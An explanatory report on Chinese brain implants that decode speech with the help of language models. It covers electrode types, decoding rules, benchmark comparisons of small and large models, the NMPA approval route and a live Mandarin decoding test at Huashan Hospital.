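# Chinese brain implants that use large language models: the evidence as they move from trials to commercial use (2026)

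## How these implants work and who makes them

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into text, speech or commands for a device. Some BCIs record this activity through the scalp. Others are implants, which require a surgeon to open the skull and place electrodes on the membrane around the brain, on the brain's surface or in the brain tissue. The intended users are people who have lost speech or movement, for instance to a spinal injury, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

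In 2026, Chinese start-ups, including NeuroXess of Shanghai, began to move brain implants paired with AI language models from small trials toward commercial use, with government backing. A news report in *Nature* on 20 May 2026 drew wide attention to this. By then, China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) had approved one implant for sale, but that device helps a paralysed hand to grasp, which doesn't require a language model. Implants and language models do separate work that is easily confused, so it helps to follow a single signal from the brain to the screen.

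### From intention to output

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, describe how a NeuroXess implant works from start to finish. Their participant was a 43-year-old woman at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai. Her doctors needed electrodes on her brain to find the source of her epileptic seizures, and she agreed to read Chinese aloud while the electrodes were in place.

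When a person speaks, or tries to, a strip of cortex on the side of the brain sends commands to the lips, jaw, tongue and larynx. When nerve cells there fire together, they strengthen the fast electrical signals at the surface above them, in a band called high gamma (roughly 70 to 150 cycles a second). This band tracks local firing and carries information about speech sounds and the movements that make them (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, *From Neurons to Conversation*, 2026). In the Huashan study, a flexible film with 256 contacts, each 1.3 millimetres across, picked up these signals. Four chips amplified them and suppressed noise, and software measured their strength every hundredth of a second.

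The recorded brain signals then go to the neural decoder, a trained model that turns them into probabilities of sounds, syllables or movements. When the system detected that the woman had begun a syllable, it passed one second of signal to two neural networks in parallel. One gave a probability for each of 394 Mandarin syllables, and the other for each of the four tones. On the day of the live test, the system used a microphone, rather than her brain signals, to detect when each syllable began.

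Even a perfect decoder of this kind could not produce Chinese text on its own, because many characters share the same syllable. Mandarin has about 418 basic syllables, or 1,298 with their tones, and some 3,500 characters in common use. The syllable *jiā* alone can stand for more than 20 characters, including those for "home", "add" and "good". A language model helps pick the right one by estimating how probable a sequence of words or characters is. Qian and colleagues used a 3-gram model, which estimates the probability of each character from the two before it. After the characters for "I" and "return", such a model should give "home" a much higher probability than "add". A search procedure then scores possible strings of characters using the probabilities from both the decoder and the language model, and outputs the string with the best score.

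In the live test, the decoder alone identified 61.5% of characters correctly, and the language model raised this to 73.1%. The language model is a 3-gram model, a very small piece of software that is essentially a table of how often characters follow one another. The system decoded these sentences without a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network with billions of parameters, trained on very large amounts of text.

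Engineers can send the decoded text to a screen, a synthetic voice or a robotic hand. If the patient wants to move something rather than speak, the decoder maps activity in the motor cortex directly to a cursor movement or the closing of a hand, so there are no words for a language model to process.

City News Service's *Scientist Turns Brain Signals Into Action as China's BCI Industry Grows* (2025) describes a NeuroXess system in which a cable runs from the electrode film to a chip under the skin near the chest. The chip sends the signals out wirelessly, and algorithms outside the body decode them. A company can therefore replace the language model, but not the electrodes, without operating on the patient.

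### Where the electrodes sit

Epidural electrodes sit outside the dura, the brain's tough outer membrane, and subdural electrodes sit beneath it, directly on the brain. Both are surface electrodes, and recording from the brain's surface is called electrocorticography. Penetrating electrodes enter the brain tissue and can record single nerve cells.

In Xinhua's *Chinese research team launches clinical trial for invasive brain-computer interface* (2025), Lu Junfeng, a neurosurgeon at Huashan, compares the types of sensor to microphones at a football match. A scalp sensor is a microphone outside the stadium that picks up the cheering, a surface electrode is one hung above the pitch, and a penetrating electrode is one clipped to a player. The comparison is fair on detail but leaves out coverage, which matters because speech involves a large area of cortex. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely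 Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) notes that penetrating arrays usually sample a small area and often need frequent recalibration, while surface grids cover a broad, continuous area. The number of channels is therefore not enough to compare implants. Casey Harrell, the American ALS patient described in The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, also has 256 electrodes, but they are in four penetrating arrays and record a different kind of signal from the film used at Huashan.

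Recording more detailed brain signals requires a more intrusive implant. Tissue reacts to a penetrating electrode, the brain shifts slightly against it, and electrodes fail, so the signal can fade over months or years, according to Khajehnejad and colleagues. Chinese developers of penetrating devices try to address this with extremely thin, flexible threads. Surface devices stay out of the tissue, which avoids injuring it directly, but they still require an operation on the skull and leave hardware in the body. It is hard to say how much safer surface devices are in practice. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) found that the published patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and that long-term follow-up was incomplete, and declined to treat any type of implant as generally safe.

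Chinese sources often call surface implants "semi-invasive" and reserve "invasive" for penetrating ones, but not consistently, so claims to be "first" often depend on which label the writer uses. The device that the NMPA approved in March 2026 is epidural. Xinhua's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025) called it semi-invasive three months before the approval, but Gong's *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved* (2026) calls it the first invasive BCI on any market.

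### What "LLM-powered" can mean

The phrase can describe at least four different jobs.

An LLM can help choose among candidate sentences during decoding. Suppose the brain signals fit "I am thirsty" and "I am thirty" almost equally well. The LLM scores how likely each sentence is, perhaps using the conversation so far, and the system prints the one with the better combined score from the brain signals and the LLM. The 3-gram model at Huashan did this in a more limited way. The brain signals still limit the result, because the system can only choose a sentence that the decoder has proposed.

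The LLM can also turn syllables into sentences after the decoder has finished. The syllables *wo yao shui jiao*, written without tones, can mean "I want to sleep" or "I want dumplings", so the LLM has to use context to choose between them. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes systems that predict small units such as phonemes (single speech sounds) or characters and use a language model to assemble them. In this role, the model can more easily make errors that nobody notices. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that in decoders that target words and sentences, a strong language model can produce fluent text that is only weakly tied to the neural evidence. Some researchers have combined decoding and sentence-building in one system. The system in *Towards an End-to-End Framework for Invasive Brain Signal Decoding* (2024) contains an LLM and learns to turn raw recordings directly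 into text, which makes it harder to tell how much of a sentence came from the patient.

Some systems instead use the LLM as an assistant that the user talks to or commands. In December 2024 surgeons at Huashan implanted a NeuroXess device in a woman with epilepsy and a tumour in the language area of her brain. She used it to exchange words with an AI model, which the company called the world's first "mind-to-AI large model" dialogue, according to Xinhua's *Brain-computer interface makes breakthrough by deciphering Chinese speech in brain* (2025). In this role the LLM receives text that has already been decoded, just as it would from a keyboard. The participant in Qian and colleagues' study also talked to an LLM, and 65.4% of the characters she sent it were correct. Chatbots often give a sensible answer to a garbled question, so a smooth exchange is poor evidence that the implant decoded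 the brain signals accurately.

People use the language of LLMs most loosely when they describe large models trained on brain signals. The Shanghai start-up INSIDE worked with Huashan on what Xinhua calls a "ChatGPT-like" model for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. At the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, Chen, Wang and Yue (2026, in *iBrain*) trained a similar model on more than 7,000 hours of recordings from inside the skull, some of them from animals. (Huashan's shared dataset, also named iBrain, is separate.) They hid half of each recording and had the model fill in the gaps, much as some text models learn to fill in missing words. They tested it on tasks such as reconstructing arm movements and telling whether a person was hearing speech. A model like this may well make a better neural decoder, but it is not a language model because it has not learned which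 words tend to follow which.

### The main Chinese developers

NeuroXess, founded in Shanghai in 2021 by the engineer Tao Hu, makes an implant with a flexible film of electrodes placed on the surface of the brain, beneath the dura. The company aims to restore speech and movement to people with ALS, high-level paralysis or stroke. Its newer version sits entirely inside the body, including the battery. Xu reports in *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface* that the company describes it as the first such system in China and the second in the world.

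Neuracle, another Shanghai company, developed the NEO device with Tsinghua University. Its electrodes are epidural, so they don't touch the brain. The coin-sized implant gets power wirelessly through a magnetic coil and controls an air-powered glove. NEO is for people aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp objects because of a spinal cord injury in the neck, and it does not help with speech.

NeuCyber, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Institute for Brain Research, makes Beinao-1 with the institute. *China's top 10 breakthroughs in science and technology in 2025* classes the device as semi-invasive, a term that places the electrodes at the brain's surface but does not specify which side of the dura they are on. Beinao-1 is meant to restore speech, as well as movement after paralysis. China Daily reports a speech vocabulary of nearly 100 common Chinese words. A related device with penetrating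 electrodes, Beinao-2, had reached animal trials at the time of that report.

StairMed, a third Shanghai firm, builds "ultra-flexible" electrodes about a hundredth the width of a human hair, according to *资本加码 技术破局 脑机接口迎产业化落地窗口期* (傅, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the industry. In a trial that Huashan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences began in March 2025, penetrating electrodes exactly matching this description were implanted in the motor cortex of a man who had lost all four limbs. Xinhua's account of the trial names no company, but the match suggests that the technology is StairMed's. The trial aims to let people with spinal injuries, amputations or ALS control computers and, later, robotic arms.

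### From first patient to sale

Before any of these devices reaches a patient, its maker must settle the design and test it in the laboratory. A feasibility trial in a few people then tests whether the implant is safe enough to continue with and whether it works at all. The registration trial is larger and follows a fixed plan at several hospitals, and the company submits its results to the NMPA.

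NEO has moved from trials to commercial use. According to the technology news site Pandaily, it was first implanted in October 2023, entered the NMPA's special review channel for innovative devices in August 2024, and began its registration trial, with 32 patients, in May 2025. It received approval on 13 March 2026, and Fudan University's *World’s First* (2026) reports the first operation on a prescription patient four months later. The special channel gives a company closer contact with the regulator but does not permit it to sell its device. NeuroXess entered the channel in July 2026, the month its registration trial began, and the makers of Beinao-1 plan to apply for registration in 2027.

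Implants of this kind fall into Class III, China's highest risk category for medical devices. According to Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use*, this means that trials can take place only at top-tier hospitals, need ethics committee review and written consent, and cannot charge participants. After approval, the maker must monitor harm and be able to trace and recall its products, and the certificate lapses after five years unless the maker renews it. Since May 2026, separate rules have made early clinical research easier to start, but a company with a finished implant cannot use them to avoid Class III registration. Approval also covers only a stated use, so the NMPA's decision on NEO, which concerns hand function after a neck injury, does not apply to any speech decoder.

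The evidence on these devices comes from every point along this route, and the conclusions it can support vary a great deal. Computer experiments on stored recordings can show how much information the electrodes captured and, because researchers can run the same data with and without a language model, how much the model adds. They cannot show that a patient could hold a conversation. Their figures also tend to be flattering. *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language* gives a median character accuracy of 71% on recordings from depth electrodes, but this is the result for its best participant. A live test in one patient proves that the chain runs in real time for that person and that task. The live sentences at Huashan were a fixed set of five, and as *Brain-to-Language Decoding* cautions, success on a closed list does not establish that a system can compose new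 sentences.

Company demonstrations show that something happened at least once, but companies usually don't show the failures. A registration trial is much stronger evidence of benefit and of common harms, though only for the patients and use it covers, and a trial of 32 people can easily miss a rare complication. Only years of use will show whether an implant lasts, and the people who live with it should judge whether it is worth having. Comparisons with foreign devices are weak when the patients and tasks differ, as they nearly always do. Government plans and funding announcements record intentions and money, and laws and ethical guidelines record duties, but none of these is evidence that an implant works.

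## Computer experiments: how much a language model adds to decoding

Researchers can trace changes in the error rate to a single part of the system by decoding the same stored recordings repeatedly and changing one part each time. Two studies from 2026 used this method and seem to disagree. In the Mandarin study, a specially trained LLM made clearly fewer mistakes than conventional software. In the English study, a small speech model made fewer mistakes than LLMs many times its size.

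### The decoding rule

Most of these systems choose the sentence that maximises

log P(brain signals | sentence) + *a* × log P(sentence)

The neural decoder supplies the first term, which measures how well a sentence fits the recording. The language model supplies the second, which measures how likely anyone is to say that sentence. The larger the weight *a*, the more the system relies on the language model relative to the brain signals. When *a* is zero, the language model has no influence.

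Real systems vary the formula slightly. The English decoder in *ALIGN* (2026) weights the neural decoder's score instead, multiplying it by 0.8, which has the same effect as an *a* of 1.25. *LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for every word, because each extra word makes a sentence less probable and the search would otherwise favor short sentences.

Suppose a patient tries to say *wo he tang*, "I drink soup". Without its tone, *tang* can also mean "sugar". Both sentences have the same three syllables, so the brain signals fit them equally well, with a probability of 0.5. The language model gives "I drink soup" a probability of 0.01 and "I drink sugar" 0.0001. (The probabilities here and in the next example are invented.) With *a* at 1 and natural logarithms, "I drink soup" scores −5.3 and "I drink sugar" −9.9, so the system prints the character for soup. Because the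 brain-signal term is the same for both sentences, any *a* above zero gives this result.

Now suppose the patient wants to see a friend named Pang and tries to say *zhao lao Pang*, "get old Pang" ("old" is a friendly form of address). Pang is a much rarer surname than Wang, and the two syllables differ only at the start. The neural decoder correctly gives Pang twice the probability of Wang, but the language model gives Wang 20 times the probability of Pang.

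| Candidate | Neural decoder | Language model | Score with *a* = 0.2 | Score with *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "get old Pang" | 0.6 | 0.001 | −1.89 | −7.42 |
| "get old Wang" | 0.3 | 0.02 | −1.99 | −5.12 |

The system prints Pang at the low weight and Wang at the high one, switching at a weight of about 0.23. The patient's brain signals were good enough to identify the right name, but at the high weight the language model overrode them. The resulting sentence reads normally but sends for the wrong person, so a nurse has no reason to question it, as she would a garbled word.

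Lowering the language model's weight would preserve the name "Pang", but it would also leave many of the neural decoder's mistakes uncorrected in other sentences. Engineers usually have to pick one weight for everything the patient might say. The weight that gives the fewest errors overall can still work badly for names and other unusual words, which are often the words that matter most.

### Why Mandarin is a hard case

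In English, a run of speech sounds usually fits only one word or a handful, so a decoder that gets the sounds right has few words left to choose from. Mandarin has about 418 syllables, ignoring tones, and each stands for about eight common characters on average, or about 30 of the 13,000 or so modern characters. Counting tones, there are about 1,300 syllables and the average falls to fewer than three common characters, but the decoder then has to get the tones right too.

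Mandarin also has little redundancy for correcting errors. If one sound in "elephant" is decoded wrongly, the result is not an English word, and software can easily repair it. A Mandarin character has between one and four speech sounds, as Qian and colleagues point out, and changing one of them tends to produce another real syllable with characters of its own. The language model can therefore detect the mistake only from the rest of the sentence, which may contain other mistakes.

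Researchers disagree about which unit to decode. Qian and colleagues chose whole syllables because they are more stable than single sounds, but they had to record nearly 400 of them, and their participant read for about nine hours over 11 days. Others split each syllable into an initial (the opening consonant) and a final (the vowel and anything after it). Mandarin has 21 initials and about 35 finals. A two- or three-hour session can cover many of these, and the decoder can then combine them into syllables the patient never read aloud.

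### Training an LLM to read syllables

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards unified brain-to-text decoding across speech production and perception*, decoded initials and finals in 12 people with epilepsy at three Chinese hospitals, one of them Huashan. Each patient had 7 to 17 depth electrodes, which are thin probes inserted deep into the brain. Doctors chose the positions to find the source of the seizures, so only some patients had good coverage of speech areas. The study's error rates don't carry over to the Chinese companies' speech implants, which use surface electrodes.

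The patients heard single characters and repeated each one a few seconds later. Ten of them had a list of 49 characters and two had a list of 161. They then heard and repeated whole sentences, 22 for the shorter list and 31 for the longer, which the researchers reserved for testing. The patients spoke these sentences slowly, at three seconds per character, and the researchers split the recordings into characters at the known times. In ordinary speech, a decoder would have to detect the syllables without known times.

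A neural network estimated the probability of each initial and each final. A beam search then used these probabilities to build syllable sequences, keeping up to 100 of the best partial sequences at each step and passing on the best 20 at the end. The search used a dictionary that the researchers had compiled from their own decoding corpora, so it could produce only words from those corpora. This made the task easier than decoding free conversation.

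The last part of the system was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a publicly available Chinese LLM with 7 billion parameters. Its vocabulary included fewer than half of the 416 toneless syllables, so the researchers added the missing ones. They then trained it in three stages, first to turn correct syllable sequences into Chinese sentences, then to pick, from 20 faulty sequences, the three closest to the correct one, and finally to write the correct sentence from those three, which may have errors in different places. They made the faulty sequences by corrupting the syllables of ordinary Chinese sentences to imitate the search's typical mistakes, and used no brain recordings in any stage.

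When patients spoke, the neural decoder identified 59.54% of initials and 50.17% of finals on average. The best figures for any patient were 85.06% and 80.19%. Even at about those best rates, 85% for initials and 80% for finals, a decoder whose errors are independent would get both parts right in 68% of syllables and a whole eight-syllable sentence right about 5% of the time. Keeping 20 candidate sequences helps considerably, but across the 12 patients the list included a fully correct sequence for only 27.65% of spoken sentences.

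For some patients, nearly all the candidates were too poor for any language model to recover the sentence. The main results for whole sentences therefore include only patients for whom more than 10% of the candidates had fewer than 30% of their syllables wrong. Seven of the 12 patients met this threshold for speaking. Their mean character error rate was 35.92%, and the best patient's was 14.71%. With the longer list, where the test sentences contained syllables that the patients had never practised, the best result was 36.06%.

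The ablation, in which the researchers removed or replaced one component at a time, covers the same favourable group. The baseline used the single best candidate and conventional input-method software, which turns typed pinyin into characters, and got 49.31% of characters wrong in spoken sentences. Replacing that software with the trained LLM reduced the error by 6.86 percentage points, and giving the LLM three candidates instead of one reduced it by another 2.80. Giving it all 20 at once brought no consistent further gain, apparently because the bad candidates outweighed the good ones. Having it first choose three of the 20 and then write the sentence did help, and accounts for most of the remaining drop to 35.92%.

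Input-method software already includes a modest language model, so these figures measure what an LLM adds to a conventional language model. The gain over no language model would be larger. The full system still got more than a third of the characters wrong, even though the researchers had selected patients with usable signals.

Without the special training, the same 7-billion-parameter model had a character error rate of 104.84%. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts characters that the model adds. A 72-billion-parameter model, also without this training, reached 55.38%, still worse than the input-method software. The researchers also tried six large commercial or openly released models. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did best of these on spoken sentences, 4.97 points behind the trained 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-5-chat-latest and Doubao-1.6 did about as well as DeepSeek. Models made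 mainly for Chinese had no clear advantage over the others.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers switched off their reasoning modes to get quick answers. Newer models might well close a five-point gap. Even then, a small model would have a practical advantage because it can run on a local machine, and hospitals in China typically keep clinical data on networks with no outside connection.

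More surprisingly, the candidates got worse when the researchers included tones in the search, even though tones separate many homophones. The share of good candidates fell from 28.23% to 10.09%, and the share of sentences with a perfect candidate fell from 27.65% to 7.69%. Part of the drop may occur because a syllable with a tone can be wrong in one more way. But the decoder also identified only 58.01% of tones in speech, although there are just four to choose from. The LLM could usually infer the tone from the context, and a wrong tone from the decoder did more harm than no tone. Tones could help if the electrodes were better placed to record the control of the larynx, which sets the pitch of the voice.

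An earlier Mandarin study relied even more on its language models. In *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language*, four patients with depth electrodes read 407 syllables for training and 100 sentences for testing. A 5-gram model and Google's pinyin software turned the decoder's leading guesses into 100 possible sentences, and a 7-billion-parameter LLM picked the one most probable as Chinese. That final choice did not depend on how well each sentence fitted the brain signals, which corresponds to a very large *a* in the decoding rule.

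For the patient with the best results, the neural decoder's first guess was right for 41.07% of initials, 50.60% of tones and 25.10% of finals, which the researchers had sorted into 11 groups of similar sounds. With the language models, 80.98% of these parts were correct. Mean character accuracy was 66.62% for this patient and between 46% and 52% for the other three. Almost every correct syllable became the correct character, except in phrases of two or three characters, which gave too little context to tell "frontier" from "preface" (both *qián yán*). Tired patients are likely to use such short phrases. And when language models contribute this much, a fluent sentence is weak evidence that the patient meant it.

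### The July 2025 announcement

Eight months before Yuan and colleagues' paper, an overlapping group of researchers announced much better figures. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Breakthrough in brain-computer interface gives voice to the voiceless* (2025), researchers at the Yansi Institute and Huashan trained a system on ten epilepsy patients, who read 54 characters aloud for 100 minutes. It recognised more than 83% of initials and more than 84% of vowels, and could decode 1,951 common characters. Li Meng, chief scientist at the Yansi Institute, and Mao Ying, Huashan's president, are also authors of the later paper.

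The announcement and the paper do not appear to report the same data. Ten of the patients in the paper shared a training list, which matches the number in the announcement, but their list had 49 characters, not 54. The announced accuracy for initials is close to that of the paper's best patient (85.06%) and far above the paper's mean (59.54%). The announced accuracy for vowels is higher than the paper's best result for finals, whether patients were speaking (80.19%) or listening (83.77%). The announcement may describe a different group of patients, a different way of counting or only the most successful cases. It doesn't give a range across patients or an error rate for whole sentences, so it is unclear which.

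The claim about 1,951 characters is also easy to misread as a measure of how often the system picks the right one. A system that decodes initials and finals can output any character whose syllable it can assemble, so a large number of possible characters follows from the design. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2025) goes further and describes the patients as communicating "through their thoughts alone", which is hard to reconcile with an account in which they read characters aloud.

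### Small models against large ones in English

Comparing decoders on equal terms requires English data, because English has shared public tests. The Brain-to-Text '24 and '25 benchmarks each consist of recordings from one person with ALS who tried to say sentences shown on a screen. The first has 12,100 sentences, recorded with 128 penetrating electrodes over four months. The second has 10,948, recorded with 256 electrodes over 20 months. The organisers keep the correct text of some sentences secret and score each team's output by word error rate, which is the number of word changes, additions and removals needed to match the correct text, divided by the number of words in that text.

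LLMs substantially improved the early benchmark scores. *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) ran several neural decoders on each sentence and gave their outputs to a version of GPT-3.5 trained to work out the correct text. This lowered the word error rate on the '24 benchmark from 8.06% to 5.77%. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) took the idea further, using an LLM to merge the outputs of ten neural decoders for the first benchmark and 29 for the second. A patient's device is unlikely to run 29 decoders at once, so the top leaderboard entries are a poor guide to what a patient could use.

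*Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they do not. The paper's system, BEST, passes the neural decoder's output to Whisper-small, a compact speech-recognition model, as though the signal came from a sound recording. An n-gram model then chooses among Whisper's candidate sentences. BEST reached word error rates of 6.19% on the '24 benchmark and 1.62% on the '25 benchmark.

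They also replaced Whisper-small with other models, using the '25 recordings. The table gives each model's lowest error rate across the training methods they tried.

| Model | Parameters | Trained mainly on | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny | 34 million | speech | 28.45% |
| Whisper-base | 74 million | speech | 21.83% |
| Whisper-small | 244 million | speech | 6.81% |
| Whisper-medium | 769 million | speech | 13.09% |
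| Whisper-large | 1.55 billion | speech | 14.60% |
| Aero1-Audio | 1.5 billion | text and speech | 8.30% |
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | text | 9.38% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | text | 10.52% |

Larger models did not always do better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the much smaller Qwen2, and Whisper improved with size up to its "small" version, then got worse. Feng and colleagues attribute this to scarce, noisy data, which a large model can easily memorise, including the noise. They conclude that how well a model suits speech matters more than its size, because brain signals from speech areas are more like sound than text.

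The table supports that conclusion only in part. Aero1-Audio beats Qwen2, a text model of the same size, but Whisper-medium and Whisper-large, which were also trained on speech, did worse than both text models. Whisper-small may have had a different advantage, because its internal representations have the same dimension as those of the neural decoder in BEST. The researchers suggest that this match makes the two easier to join. The safest reading is that the parts of the system have to suit each other, and that training on speech is one good way to make them do so.

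BEST is also larger than its reported size suggests. Feng and colleagues report 59 million parameters, which cannot include all of Whisper-small's 244 million. Its n-gram language model is simple, but the computer has to hold the model's whole table of word sequences in memory. The version with the best scores uses a 5-gram model that needs 320 GiB, far more than a portable computer typically has. A 4-gram model cuts this to 32 GiB and raises the error rates only slightly, to 6.54% and 1.96%. With no n-gram model, the system needs only 5 GiB, but the error rates rise to 12.61% and 5.17%.

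Using an LLM can reduce the memory that decoding needs. Feghhi and colleagues put an LLM with a billion parameters inside the search, where it rescored the candidates about once a second. This let them use a much smaller n-gram model and cut memory use from about 320 GB to about 10 GB, with slightly better accuracy than the standard decoder. When the LLM rescored the candidates only at the end of the sentence, the error rate on the '24 validation set rose from 14.17% to 17.17%. It also rose, to 15.89%, when they used an LLM that had not been fine-tuned on sentences from the benchmarks.

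The most direct challenge came in November 2026 from *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). Its system uses three specialised versions of the text-writing part of a 1.7-billion-parameter speech-recognition model. One version drafts a sentence from the neural features, another drafts one from the probabilities of speech sounds, and the third compares both drafts with the neural features and produces the final sentence. Without an n-gram model, the system had a word error rate of 6.93% on the '24 benchmark and 3.61% on the public part of the '25 test, compared with 12.61% and 5.17% for BEST without its n-gram model. So a larger model can be more accurate when neither system uses an n-gram model, at least if the larger model has been trained on speech.

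The Mandarin and English results conflict much less than they appear to, because in both cases preparing a model for this unusual kind of input helped more than adding parameters. Yuan and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model with the right training beat far larger ones without it. Feng and colleagues found that a small speech model beat larger text models. Such preparation probably matters more in Mandarin, where the model has to turn bare syllables into characters as well as correct errors.

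### The neural decoder sets the limit

Language models make a large difference in all of these experiments, but they don't make up for a poor neural decoder. Feng and colleagues gave three neural decoders the same language models and tested them on the '25 validation sentences. With no n-gram model, their own decoder had a word error rate of 6.81%, compared with 10.52% for a standard Transformer and 10.93% for an older recurrent network. With the same 5-gram model, the rates fell to 2.57%, 3.81% and 5.41%. The weaker decoders improved by more percentage points because they had more errors to correct, but the ranking didn't change.

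With a language model, the weakest decoder had a lower error rate than the strongest decoder without one (5.41% against 6.81%). Anyone comparing two implants by their final error rates could therefore mistake better software for better electrodes. The gain also depends on the text the language model was trained on. With a 5-gram model poorly matched to the benchmark, the researchers' own decoder improved only from 6.81% to 6.24%. Benchmark scores depend on a language model that suits the benchmark's sentences, and it may suit a patient's own way of talking less well.

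The Mandarin study shows the same limit more clearly. Its main analysis of spoken sentences excluded five of the 12 patients because their candidates were too poor for any language model to use. The best neural decoder that Yuan and colleagues tested identified initials and finals about 6 to 8 points more accurately than the runner-up. That modest lead more than doubled the share of spoken sentences with a perfect candidate, from 12.86% to 27.65%. Small gains in identifying initials and finals, whether from a better neural decoder or better signals, can thus lead to much larger gains by the end of the decoding process.

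Neural decoders still have plenty of room to improve. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) reports a decoder that got 23.80% of characters wrong on the '25 validation sentences with no language model, while the neural decoder in BEST got 8.96% wrong. However, a decoder that identifies small units more accurately can still get more words wrong. When Feng and colleagues deliberately overtrained their decoder, its error rate on single speech sounds in the '24 recordings fell from 13.21% to 12.19%, but its word error rate rose from 15.04% to 16.92% because its guesses had become overconfident and harder to combine into sentences. This is another reason to be careful with an announcement that gives only the share of initials and vowels decoded correctly.

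The decoding rule explains why a language model cannot fill the gap. If the brain signals barely distinguish one sentence from another, the first term is nearly the same for all of them, so the second term determines the choice and the system prints whatever people most often say. As the recording gets worse, the output reflects the language model more, but it can remain just as fluent.

Tests on stored recordings are well suited to measuring how much a language model adds, because the researchers, unlike a carer at the bedside, know which sentence the patient was supposed to say. But the patient never sees the output, so researchers can't learn whether they would have noticed a mistake, corrected it or spoken differently to avoid it. The Mandarin studies are also limited because all their patients could speak normally, whereas the intended users cannot. Error rates also treat all mistakes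 as equal. Writing "she" for "he" (both *tā*) counts as one wrong character, and so does writing "Wang" for "Pang" when asking for someone, even though the second mistake could bring the wrong person.

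## Live speech decoding in single patients

In a live test, the system decodes each syllable as the patient produces it, and the patient sees the result. Chinese teams have reported live tests in Mandarin since the end of 2024, mostly in one patient at a time. The best documented is Qian and colleagues' study at Huashan Hospital with a NeuroXess implant, published in *Science Advances* in November 2025. Most of the later and more impressive figures come from announcements.

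### Thirteen days with a NeuroXess implant

The participant, a 43-year-old woman with epilepsy, could speak, which made the research much easier because the researchers always knew what she had said and when. Her surgeons, who were looking for the source of her seizures, laid the film of 256 electrodes over the lower part of the cortex that controls the mouth and throat, and over neighbouring areas involved in hearing and language. After 13 days they took the film out, and in a second operation they removed the tissue causing the seizures.

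She spent most of the recording time reading single characters aloud, three times each, at about 30 readings a minute. She could not read pinyin, so for each syllable the researchers looked for a character she knew, and played her a recording if they found none. They settled on 394 syllables. She read 130 of them aloud 60 times each and the other 264 at least 30 times each, nearly 16,000 readings in all.

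The decoder needed much of this repetition. It identified 20.4% of syllables correctly after training on five readings of each, and 55.6% after training on 20. At her pace, reading every syllable 20 times takes more than four hours, which is a lot to ask of someone with ALS.

With all the data, the decoder identified a median of 71.2% of syllables, compared with about 0.25% by guessing. It identified 69.1% of tones, which is less impressive because there are only four to choose from. Qian and colleagues think the tone signal was weaker because the film did not fully cover the area that controls the larynx.

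Both figures come from stored recordings. The researchers repeatedly set aside a random tenth of the readings for testing and trained the decoder on most of the rest. Because the woman read each character three times in a row, the training data often included a very similar reading recorded a second or two before the test reading. That probably made the results look somewhat better than they would on a new day.

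The live test took place on the eleventh and last day of recording, with a microphone marking the start of each syllable. The syllable and tone networks received one second of brain signal, from 0.3 seconds before that point to 0.7 seconds after it. A dictionary converted the most likely syllable and tone combinations into candidate characters, and a beam search weighed the ten best against the 3-gram model's probabilities.

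The woman read a fixed set of five sentences six times, pausing between characters. The typical live score was 61.5% of characters correct from brain signals alone and 73.1% with the 3-gram model. The 99% confidence intervals, 50.0% to 73.1% without the model and 61.5% to 80.8% with it, overlap considerably, but the improvement was statistically significant in a paired test. All of these percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the five sentences contained 26 characters in total. If so, the language model raised the typical score from 16 correct characters to 19.

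The researchers had trained the language model on the experiment's own sentences, an advantage it would not have in free conversation. The score for brain signals alone also depended on the microphone, which supplied the timing, and on the dictionary, which must have narrowed the choice of characters. With all 3,500 common characters to choose from, the system would often have had to guess between homophones.

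The researchers have since built a detector that uses brain signals to find the start of a syllable, with a delay of about a fifth of a second. It worked on this woman's data and on data from a second epilepsy patient, even for silent speech. This removes one obstacle to using the system with people who cannot make a sound, but the researchers have not yet shown that the whole system works in such a patient.

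The woman could choose from a menu what to do with her decoded words. The system decoded 65.4% of characters correctly when she sent the words to an LLM, which took no part in the decoding, compared with 76.9% when she spoke through a digital avatar and 78.3% when she commanded a robotic arm.

The reported speed of 49.7 characters a minute is the rate at which the system could have decoded the woman's speech had she spoken faster. Qian and colleagues calculated it from the system's latency, the roughly 1.2 seconds it needed to process each character. She actually read the sentences at about 30 characters a minute, roughly the same pace as she read single characters.

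### What a percentage means for a sentence

If errors are independent, a system that decodes 71.2% of characters correctly would get a ten-character sentence entirely right only about 3% of the time (0.712¹⁰). At the live accuracy of 73.1%, this rises to about 4%. It would be 35% at 90% accuracy and 60% at 95%.

Controlling the robotic arm was a small practical test of this. Commands were one to three characters long, and every character had to be right. With 78.3% of characters correct, 54.0% of commands were correct. If errors were independent, 61% of two-character commands and 48% of three-character commands would be correct, so the result is about what the calculation predicts.

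Errors in longer sentences tend to cluster, because a language model that gets one character wrong may choose the next to fit it. At the same average accuracy, clustered errors leave more sentences free of mistakes than independent errors would. A sentence with one mistake may also still be understandable. Even so, a system that gets 71% of characters right will make several mistakes in most sentences of ordinary length, and the listener will have to guess at the meaning.

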